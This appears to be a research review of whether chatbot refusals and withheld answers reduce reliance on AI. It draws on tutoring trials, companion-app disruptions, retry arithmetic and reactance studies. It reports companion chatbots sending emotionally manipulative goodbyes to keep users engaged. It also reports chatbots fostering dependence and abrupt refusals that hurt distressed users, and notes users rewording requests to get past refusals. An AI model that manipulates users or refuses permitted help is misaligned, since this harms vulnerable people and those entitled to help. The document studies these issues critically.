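A much larger trial offers better evidence on learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied maths students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 on topics that made up about 15% of the term's maths.

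One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work.

AI helped students while they had it. When they later had to work without it, students who had used GPT Base, the ordinary chatbot, got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice and so learned less.

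This is good evidence that a tutor which withholds answers can protect students' learning. The hints may not explain the whole effect, though, because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input. A chatbot with the same input that still gave answers might have prevented some of the harm. The benefit was also modest, since students who practised with GPT Tutor later did only about as well as classmates who had practised without AI.

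GPT Tutor gave stuck students a hint so they could continue, whereas Elenchus responded to participants who wanted facts with another question. The GPT Tutor trial supports an AI that gives less but more useful help, which is closer to redirection than to a flat refusal.

The reported harm to grades is evidence about the effects of overreliance, but it doesn't show how often students used AI for homework afterwards. Students who had used GPT Tutor might have relied less on ordinary chatbots because they understood more maths, or used AI more because they had found it a good way to study.

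### Who gives up when the AI is gone?

Relying on a chatbot could also make people less willing to struggle with a problem, which would give them a reason to use it again. Liu and colleagues tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. The researchers gave GPT-5 the solutions to a series of problems and let some participants ask it for help. They then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all the problems without AI.

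| Experiment | People analysed | Solved the final problems: earlier AI / never AI | Skipped them: earlier AI / never AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not statistically significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes did worse every time. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with a chatbot could pass that test using its answers. This kept more people with weak maths skills in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before they got any help. This made the comparison fairer, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

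The skipped problems are harder to interpret. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping suggests people didn't want to try. But their pay didn't depend on their answers either, and some may have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. In the second experiment, the control group also lost a sidebar, though it had contained only solutions they had already seen.

The result most relevant to an AI that withholds answers is that people who asked the chatbot for hints did better afterwards than those who mainly asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

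People who asked the chatbot for hints did better than those who took direct answers. If those who took direct answers had done as well, the AI group's average would have risen from 71% to about 78%, roughly level with the control group's 77%. But giving everyone hints might not have had this effect, because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.

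The results suggest that such differences mattered. The 37 people (12%) who said they hadn't used the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had used AI, so the chatbot's answers can't explain the gap. With so few people, chance may have played a part, but those who ignored the chatbot were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The test at the start hadn't found significant differences between the groups, but it had only three easy questions.

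Liu and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI could reinforce itself. People who see a chatbot finish tasks in seconds may come to expect that speed, which makes working alone feel slower and more tiring. They may also never find out what they can do alone. If this is right, an AI that sometimes made people do the work themselves could keep their expectations realistic. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, and they measured performance immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

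The researchers call it an open question whether an AI that asks guiding questions would avoid the loss of persistence. They expect such measures to be "band-aids" because people would still be tempted to hand over their work. They would rather have developers train AI to value what people can do without it.

### Earlier experiments with thinking first

Before chatbots became popular, researchers had tried to stop people from accepting bad AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

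Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. Across the three obstacles, the average was 48%. The differences between the obstacles were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that making a first judgement works better than waiting.

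Across all the meals, however, people with the obstacles found the right ingredient about as often as people without them (57% against 56%). Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they presumably did slightly worse when it was right. An obstacle can make people reject good advice along with bad. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The obstacles tended to help people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. People who dislike the effort may be the most likely to overrely on AI and the first to turn the obstacles off.

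In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues tried to make an AI's answers harder to get only where people didn't need them. Their 100 participants took a short quiz on four subjects, then answered more multiple-choice questions, during which they could click to see the AI's answer. In the group with friction, anyone who had beaten the AI in a subject saw a message comparing their score with the AI's and had to click again to see its answer.

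People in this group looked at the AI's answers less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had to click twice. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that friction on some requests reduces reliance more generally, though only within a session of about half an hour.

Relying less on the AI wasn't necessarily good for participants, because it got about 90% of the biology questions right while they averaged 67%. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who had learned the AI was poor at maths may have assumed it was poor at biology too, or become more confident in themselves.

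The extra click may also matter less than the message. One participant said the prompt was a major factor because it showed they were more likely than the AI to be right. That message was possible because the AI got only about 30% of the maths questions right, and the researchers had deliberately made it worse at two other subjects. Today's chatbots would beat most people on such questions, so an honest message would often encourage them to click.

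### Do students stay in study mode?

Some chatbots now let users choose to get less direct help. OpenAI introduced Study Mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning. Both take a student through a problem step by step and ask questions along the way. They are weak commitment devices, because a student can switch back to the ordinary chatbot at any time.

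It is unclear how often students do that. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet systematically evaluated these features in live classrooms. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* likewise reports little evidence on how students use questioning tutors outside controlled settings. It cites a chemistry course in which adding a chatbot to a discussion exercise gave promising results, but significantly fewer students took part.

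OpenAI and Google could, for example, use their own records to count how often someone asks a question in the study feature and then asks it again in an ordinary chat a few minutes later. This count would miss students who go to another company's chatbot. Simply comparing the grades of students who use the feature with those who don't would have the same selection problem as studies of voluntary gambling limits.

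One compromise is to withhold answers at first and provide them if the student insists. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) studies a chatbot for learning mathematical proof that kept giving students answers directly, so the researchers instructed it to ask guiding questions. It still gives an answer to a student who specifically requests one. This lets a student who is badly stuck move on, but a student in a hurry soon learns to request the answer.

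People's goals also affect whether they tolerate a chatbot's questions. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors looking for ways to improve their teaching tried one chatbot that asked questions and another that gave long explanations. They wrote more to the one that asked questions, and those who wanted to think more deeply tended to prefer it. Instructors who wanted a quick answer preferred the one that explained, and one said of the chatbot that asked questions, "I just want it to give me the solution".

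People who worry about relying on AI may still have good reasons to want it to do the task. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used AI. They describe people who keep using tools they distrust because giving them up would mean falling behind colleagues. A chatbot's refusal doesn't reduce that pressure, and a student with a deadline can look for another chatbot that will help. A teacher could require a whole course to use a tutor that only gives hints, so that nobody falls behind by following the rule, but the teacher can't see which tools students use at home.

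## Does a companion chatbot that refuses loosen attachment or cause harm?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people become less attached to a companion chatbot when it starts refusing them. The closest evidence comes from studies of updates that suddenly made companions colder or removed some of their features. Posts on user forums showed more distress after these updates, but the studies didn't measure whether anyone's attachment weakened, and some users rebuilt the same companion elsewhere.

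When a companion chatbot refuses a request, a user who is attached to it may feel rejected by a friend or partner, while a student whose chatbot won't write an essay loses some time. The way a chatbot refuses could therefore matter as much as whether it refuses.

### Three ways to reply

Suppose someone talks to a companion chatbot every evening and, at 1 am, asks it to stay up with them again. One designed to limit reliance might give any of these invented replies.

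| Reply | Example | What happens to the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't continue this conversation." | It ends without an explanation |
| Warm refusal with a reason | "I've liked hearing about your day, but you wanted to be asleep by midnight, so I'm stopping here." | It ends, and the user knows why |
| Redirection | "That sounds like a lonely evening. Could you ring your sister tomorrow and tell her about it?" | It can carry on |

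Flat and warm refusals both add friction because they end the conversation. Redirection lets the conversation continue, and a user can ignore it as easily as a break reminder. A flat refusal seems the most likely of the three to feel like rejection, but the person may be attached to the warmth that a warm one offers.

Studies of real users rarely separate the effects of different kinds of refusal, because companies have usually changed a feature or a whole model rather than the wording of one answer.

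### When Replika and ChatGPT changed

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Users could still talk to the same companion about other things, so the change resembled a partial refusal. It also applied to adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection, according to the Harvard news report *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

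ChatGPT users experienced a milder change in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many had liked GPT-4o's warmth, and the new model reportedly seemed colder and flattered them less. The change was mainly in tone and personality, so it is weaker evidence about refusals than the Replika case.

For a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of the two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had turned into someone else. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health,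 with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These percentages are shares of posts, not of people. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative. If an update prompts 400 extra negative posts and nothing else changes, the negative share rises from 13% to 38% (530 of 1,400). Those 400 posts could come from 400 people or from 40 people who each post ten times. De Freitas also told Boles that the study is based on people's language rather than clinical assessments, and that he expected the average person to react less strongly than these Reddit users.

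The rise may have been larger on the Replika forums because people use the app for intimacy. But Replika also gave no warning, while OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, so we can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered.

### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended a companion that people were already using. In half of these cases, the company acted at least partly for safety or to comply with laws or other outside rules.

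For 19 of the 30, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the language of grief. To account for changes unrelated to companions, the researchers also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

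Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a disruption, and grief language became more intense. On several measures, the rise was larger when the disruption removed something that supported the relationship, or when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations or say goodbye.

Five of the 30 disruptions resemble refusals, because the companion stayed but new rules limited what users could say to it or get from it. In one, Character.AI restricted romantic conversations for teenagers. In another, ChatGPT began passing some emotional conversations to a different model. None of the five changes came with adequate notice, and four came with no practical help. If these restrictions distressed people, it may be partly because of how the companies introduced them.

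The way Do and colleagues chose their cases probably exaggerates the typical harm. They included a change only if users lost access completely or there was a documented negative reaction, so a new limit that users accepted without complaint would be left out. This affects comparisons between the listed cases less, but it makes their average harm a poor forecast of the harm from the next restriction.

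### Did attachment fall?

A rise in grief doesn't show that an attachment has weakened. People grieve for a companion because they still want it, and De Freitas found that users longed to have theirs restored. Two weeks, or even 30 days, may also be too short to detect a weakening attachment. Someone might feel terrible for the first two weeks but need the chatbot less after three months, as people do after a break-up.

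In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again after users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and later set a final shutdown date of 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. Its return meant that users who might have got used to life without GPT-4o could go back to it.

Other users work around a change themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who preserve a relationship through model updates by telling the chatbot how to behave, or by moving their companion to another platform. Do and colleagues cite similar behaviour among 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Many described the closure as a death, literal or metaphorical, and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. In these cases, people remained attached after they stopped using the original product.

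Some teenagers left Character.AI after it became more restrictive. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Neuroscience News story, draws on 318 posts by users aged 13 to 17. Some cut down because they realised the platform was harming them, some because they became busier with friends and other parts of offline life, and some because new restrictions frustrated them. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025, before the company banned under-18s from open-ended chats.

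An app that becomes annoying may be quite useful to a teenager who wants to stop using it and can't. But someone who leaves because the app got worse may still feel a need for it, and the posts don't show whether these teenagers moved to a rival app. Like the other Reddit accounts, they also leave out anyone who quit without writing about it.

Stressing in a refusal that the companion is only a machine probably wouldn't help much. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. In those posts, knowing that a companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief.

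### A companion that is colder from the start

There is better evidence on how attachment forms. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) assigned 2,026 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

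The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to produce five versions and assigned people to them at random. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

People with the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when their conversations ended, and relied on the chatbot about 3 points more. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. But they didn't find the chatbot more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better at the end of the month. So a cooler companion would probably make a new user slightly less attached, with little downside.

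But attachment peaked with the moderately warm versions, not the warmest. A company that toned down an extremely affectionate companion might therefore make it more appealing and its users more attached.

At the end of the month, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that some of these people were just curious how such a formal system would respond. Even so, a cold reply at an emotional moment seems to have upset some people after only a month with the chatbot.

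None of the chatbot versions in the trial was designed to refuse requests, and no participant had a warm companion replaced with a cold one, as many ChatGPT users felt had happened to them in August 2025. A cold chatbot might keep some people from becoming attached but hurt others who already are, so the trial can't show that making an existing companion colder would loosen its users' attachment.

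### The case against abrupt refusals

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a sudden refusal can itself harm someone in distress. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm", meaning harm caused by the safety measure rather than the original problem. In their account, a person confides in a chatbot and comes to feel safe with it, then mentions something that triggers a safety rule. The chatbot replies with a standard disclaimer or a helpline number. The person feels rejected or ashamed just when they most need support, and may be less willing to ask anyone for help again.

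Ni and Yang draw a comparison with psychotherapy, where ending treatment suddenly with no transition is unethical because the client may feel abandoned. They accept that a chatbot isn't a therapist and that its users haven't agreed to shared goals or treatment, but they think the sense of trust can be similar enough for its loss to hurt in a similar way.

This is plausible, but their paper is a viewpoint article, which they describe as conceptual. Its main example is one anonymised post on the Chinese social network RedNote, from a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. The post doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the person would have been better off if the chatbot had continued.

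The argument also concerns refusals in a crisis, such as a conversation about self-harm, whereas a refusal meant to reduce reliance could come at a calmer time. For example, a companion chatbot could explain its limits during an ordinary conversation and apply them the following week.

Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were more attached. How people interpret an ending also seems to matter. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online communities of companion users and found that reactions depended partly on whom people held responsible and whether they thought the loss was final. Someone who blames a change in company rules may cope better than someone who thinks the companion no longer wants them.

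Ni and Yang propose a gentler procedure, the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot mentions its limits early on, before any crisis. When a rule applies, it first acknowledges how the person feels, then explains the rule in plain language and makes clear that the limit is about its design, not about them. It then offers two to four options, such as a calming exercise, help with a message to someone they trust, or a plan to call a helpline.

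Nobody appears to have tested this procedure. In the sample wording for its last stage, the chatbot praises the user's progress and says it looks forward to their return. That makes sense for someone in crisis who might otherwise have no support, but it also invites people to come back when they are trying to spend fewer evenings with a companion chatbot.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

A chatbot may not need to refuse at all if it can discourage reliance while staying friendly. OpenAI has published the most figures on this approach. With advice from clinicians, it wrote a guide to good and bad replies when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, then trained an updated version of GPT-5 to follow it.

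| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use that fell short of the guide | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| Replies to difficult conversations that clinicians judged undesirable | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |
| Replies to over 1,000 difficult test conversations that an automated grader judged acceptable | The previous GPT-5 | 97%, up from 50% |

All of these figures describe only the chatbot's replies. They don't show what users did next, or whether better replies made them less attached.

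The guide also defines success by what OpenAI wanted the model to do, which may not loosen an attachment. In OpenAI's sample reply to the user who prefers AI to real people, the chatbot says it is available at any time, then ends with its question. A user could easily answer that question and keep talking for another hour.

A figure like 97% depends partly on the grader, because the replies are hard to judge. Across emotional reliance and the other mental health topics that OpenAI tested, clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage attachment, used two AI models to grade the same 800 simulated conversations. Their grades ranked the eight chatbots in the same order but led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons.

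Still, the training could well have helped. Replies that respect a user's other relationships are presumably better than replies that compete with them, and waiting for a long trial before making that change would be unreasonable. OpenAI could also look for an effect on users in its own data, for example by checking whether people who showed signs of attachment one month still showed them three months later.

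### When there is nobody to redirect to

Redirection depends on the user having somewhere else to go. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews. Several had stopped or never started therapy because of the cost. One couldn't pay $200 or afford the reduced rate an online therapy service offered.

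Others had friends and family but didn't want to burden them with the same complaints again. A suggestion to talk to someone might be useful to these people if it came with help, such as a draft first message. But one participant said they had no one to talk to and wished they did. Suggesting that this participant reach out to others might make them feel lonelier.

Most participants used the chatbot to fill gaps in their other support, not to replace it. Vecchione and colleagues warn that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack of alternatives. If so, a chatbot that refuses these users would remove support they have without making other support easier to get.

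### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Some companion chatbots try to stop people from leaving, which is the opposite of refusing. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested the six most-downloaded companion apps by saying goodbye to their chatbots 1,200 times. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the chatbot before saying it had to go.

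In 43% of cases, the chatbot replied with an emotionally manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at something interesting, such as a selfie the chatbot had just taken. Some described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

This matters most for heavy users, who are the most likely to say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye, but more than half of the longest conversations did.

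The researchers then ran experiments in which 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion that answered their goodbye either neutrally or manipulatively. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The baseline is probably low, because someone who has said goodbye has little reason to continue. If people normally sent one message for every four goodbyes, for example, 14 times as many would be three and a half messages per goodbye.

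People stayed out of curiosity and out of anger at the attempt to control them (a form of reactance), rather than enjoyment. Someone who objects by replying "I said I'm leaving" is still using the chatbot.

A refusal could provoke the same kind of anger. A user who is refused wants to continue, so they have even more reason to argue than the people in these experiments, who wanted to leave when the chatbot pressed them to stay. An attached user might spend 20 minutes demanding an explanation, pleading, or trying different wordings. None of the experiments tested this. A lockout would at least prevent the argument from continuing in the same app.

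Irritation may have a different effect later, because manipulative replies to a user's goodbye also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. But De Freitas and colleagues measured those intentions in people who had just met the companion for an experiment. Someone who has confided in a companion for two years may be just as angry and keep using it.

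## Would a refusal work the way a cooling-off period does?

A refusal probably wouldn't work like a cooling-off period unless it were much firmer and more predictable than chatbot refusals tend to be. A cooling-off period makes people wait whatever they say, but after a refusal a person can usually reword the request and try again within seconds, while the urge is still as strong. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly, so this conclusion relies on arithmetic, logs of refusals made for other purposes, and older psychology research.

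### Where the two differ

| | Cooling-off period | Refusal by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Time or money spent | What the user writes |
| When it ends | At a known moment | When a request gets through, possibly the next one |
| Who gets it | Everyone who reaches the threshold | People whose messages the model treats as a problem, with some chance involved |
| Whether arguing helps | No | Sometimes |
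| Who delivers it | The operator or the app | The chatbot, which the user may be attached to |

A cooling-off period works mainly by making the person wait. In the worked example of present bias, the late-night session seems worth 2.5 units at 11 pm but −2.5 at breakfast, when the pleasure is still in the future. Waiting puts the pleasure back in the future. A refusal doesn't create that delay if the user's next message might succeed.

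Unlike a timer, a refusal can depend on the content, which is a big advantage. A chatbot could help with a job application but decline to continue a fantasy story. But people can also learn which words to avoid, whereas Norsk Tipping's gamblers couldn't shorten a 15-minute break by describing their gambling differently. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, some of them users and some mental health professionals, about refusals in conversations about mental health. One user preferred blunt refusals because they made it clear that something she had said had triggered the system. Someone who learns that "I need you" leads to a refusal may stop writing it and talk for just as long.

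Whether a chatbot refuses a request depends partly on chance, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) found cases in public chat logs where the same model refused a request in one conversation and answered an identical one in another. A user who gets a refusal therefore has some reason to think it isn't final.

Finally, a refusal from a companion can feel personal, as it did for many Replika users. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed became angry and sad when ChatGPT wouldn't continue, and said, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another, who thought of the chatbot as a tool, still felt "kind of betrayed". A countdown on a gambling website may irritate people, but they are unlikely to take it as a personal rejection.

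### When does it pay to try again?

Suppose a chatbot refuses to continue at 11 pm. The session is still worth 2.5 units to the user in that moment, rewording the request takes 1 unit of effort, and the new wording succeeds with probability p. The expected gain from one more try is 2.5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.4.

If each request has the same chance p of succeeding, regardless of earlier refusals, a user who thought the first attempt was worthwhile has the same reason to try again. The user therefore keeps trying until a request succeeds, which takes 1/p attempts on average.

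| Chance that rewording works | Average attempts needed | What the session is worth after that effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 |

Whenever retrying is worthwhile, the average hassle is below 2.5 units, which is less than the 3 units that sent the person to bed in the original example. A refusal that people can usually get past by retrying therefore adds a little hassle to a session that happens anyway.

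If p is below 0.4, the user stops retrying, but they may not go to bed. If switching to another chatbot takes 2 units of effort and always works, the session there is worth a net 0.5, so they switch. A firm refusal ends chatbot use for the evening only when switching takes too much effort or the alternative isn't good enough. That is most likely for someone attached to one particular companion, who may also be hurt most by the refusal. The experiment with Elenchus couldn't show switching, because participants had only one chatbot for each paragraph.

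Stronger urges also make people more persistent. On the worse night in the original example, the session is worth 4 units in the moment and does more harm the next day. Retrying is then worth the effort whenever p is above 0.25. If retrying works three times in ten, a refusal would stop the ordinary session but not the more harmful one.

Kireyev provides some evidence about what people do after a real refusal. Because chatbots' responses are partly random, a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer nearly the same request in another. Kireyev compared such conversations to see whether the user sent another message. In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

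When users wrote again after a refusal, 58% of their non-blank follow-ups repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal with more manipulative tactics. In one group of users, retries that took almost no effort often succeeded.

So refusals end some conversations, but these were mostly refusals of risky content by older models, on research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. The logs also record only whether a conversation continued, so someone counted as having stopped could have started a new chat a minute later or opened another company's chatbot.

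### How long do chatbots hold their position?

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) report on 2,550 scripted conversations they ran with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion to contact another person or a service, up to ten times. The researchers counted how many times the user said no before the chatbot stopped making such suggestions.

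This tests redirection in a crisis, not refusals meant to reduce dependence. Giving way may also be reasonable in a crisis, since arguing could drive away someone who needs help. Still, it shows how consistently chatbots hold a position that a user rejects.

All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, almost always in their first reply, but they differed in how long they persisted after it was rejected. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through 9.94 of the ten rejections, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped after the first rejection in at least half of their conversations.

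| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended outside help after ten rejections | Replies after a rejection that urged outside help | Replies after a rejection that asked about the user's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 89.5% | 97.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% |

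A chatbot can hold its position without helping the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its advice but rarely asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the opposite. Of the replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

The differences matter more for whether a refusal can work as friction. A player at Norsk Tipping got a break of a set length, however distressed or persuasive they were. In the chatbot study, the limit depended mainly on which chatbot the user had opened. Users who expressed an intent to act got only 1.26 more rounds of recommendations, on average, than those who expressed a passive wish to be dead. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner, and in OpenAI's two pairs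 persistence fell by about half. An update can therefore loosen a limit without anyone deciding that it should.

Chatbots that stopped redirecting sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When the user said they would rather keep talking to Claude Opus 5, it answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That may comfort someone in a crisis, but giving the same answer to a dependent user every evening would encourage the dependence that redirection was supposed to reduce.

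The simulated user gave the same scripted answers every time, but real people explain themselves and change their minds. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies may add to their apps, so ordinary users may get different replies.

### Could an occasional yes make people more persistent?

Psychologists have known since the 1940s and 1950s that behaviour can last longer without rewards if the rewards used to be unreliable. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes the usual experiment. Participants first get a reward for a response, either every time or only sometimes, and then the rewards stop or shrink. Those rewarded only sometimes generally keep responding for longer.

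One explanation is that people whose rewording has worked only some of the time need more failures to notice that anything has changed. If rewording a request has always worked, a single failure suggests that something is different. If it has worked half the time, three failures in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, so a fourth try is reasonable.

Researchers have linked the effect to slot machines, which pay out rarely and unpredictably. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites research in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational ones to stop responding after the rewards ended. It also notes that evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling is sparse.

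By analogy, a companion chatbot that refuses to keep talking late at night on Monday but gives in on Tuesday may teach its user that arguing with a refusal can work. If the company later made the refusals firm, this user might argue for longer than someone whose chatbot had never refused before. Introducing refusals gradually, with inconsistent ones at first, could therefore be worse than switching to firm refusals on a known date.

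This is only an analogy, because nobody seems to have tested it with chatbots. The effect concerns how long people keep trying after rewards stop, so it doesn't imply that occasional refusals make them want the chatbot more. People can also read that a rule has changed instead of discovering it through repeated failure. The persistent users in Kireyev's logs might have learned that retrying works, or might have been stubborn to begin with.

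### Would people accept a refusal they had chosen?

Research on reactance suggests that people accept a restriction more readily when it is certain to take effect. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) compared restrictions that were sure to come into effect with identical ones that were not. When a restriction was certain, people viewed it more favourably than a control group did and cared less about the freedom they were losing. When it was uncertain, they viewed it less favourably than the control group and cared more about that freedom.

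The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* describes one of the experiments, in which people read about lower speed limits in cities. According to Laurin, fighting a fixed restriction wastes effort, but when people have a chance of winning, it is useful for them to want the forbidden thing more. A refusal that users might overcome resembles a restriction they have a chance of defeating, so it could provoke more resistance than a lockout with no override, even though it is easier to get past.

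Not every study finds such differences. *Turning Restriction Into Change* compared a voluntary environmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one of them absolute. Average reactance was 2.13 for the voluntary version and 2.28 and 2.51 for the mandatory ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only about 110 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

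People may also object less to a restriction they don't notice. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. A chatbot that says "I won't continue" draws attention to the restriction just when the user wants to go on. A company could instead make replies shorter and duller after midnight, but that would hide the limit from the user. One person interviewed by Tang and colleagues had learned to recognise disguised refusals, and said they polluted the voice that was supposed to support her.

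According to *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, people who face a restriction in a social interaction may argue against it, disparage whoever imposed it, or become aggressive. Users can do all of this in the same chat where the chatbot refused them. Even a refusal meant to help may provoke this resistance. *Don’t touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats that change people's settings, notes that reactance can occur even when the person ostensibly benefits.

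A refusal the user chose in advance might avoid some of these problems. If someone tells a companion chatbot at breakfast not to continue their story after midnight, the refusal that night enforces their own decision and can remind them why they made it. *Developing Digital Self-Regulation in Adolescence* proposes that teenagers are more likely to adopt a limit as their own if it has a clear justification, and less likely if it seems arbitrary or controlling. This is a hypothesis about limits set by parents, but users should find it hard to dismiss a reason they wrote themselves as arbitrary.

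Lukoff and colleagues warn that people can react against a strict tool even when they installed it to control their own behaviour. Any change to the limit would have to wait until the next day, as with the phone limits. Otherwise, the user could type "forget what I said this morning" at 11 pm. The company would also need to enforce the limit outside the model so that no wording could get past it. The refusal would then be a cooling-off period that the chatbot announces, with a fixed time, a known end and no room for argument.

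### Should an assistant decide what is good for an adult?

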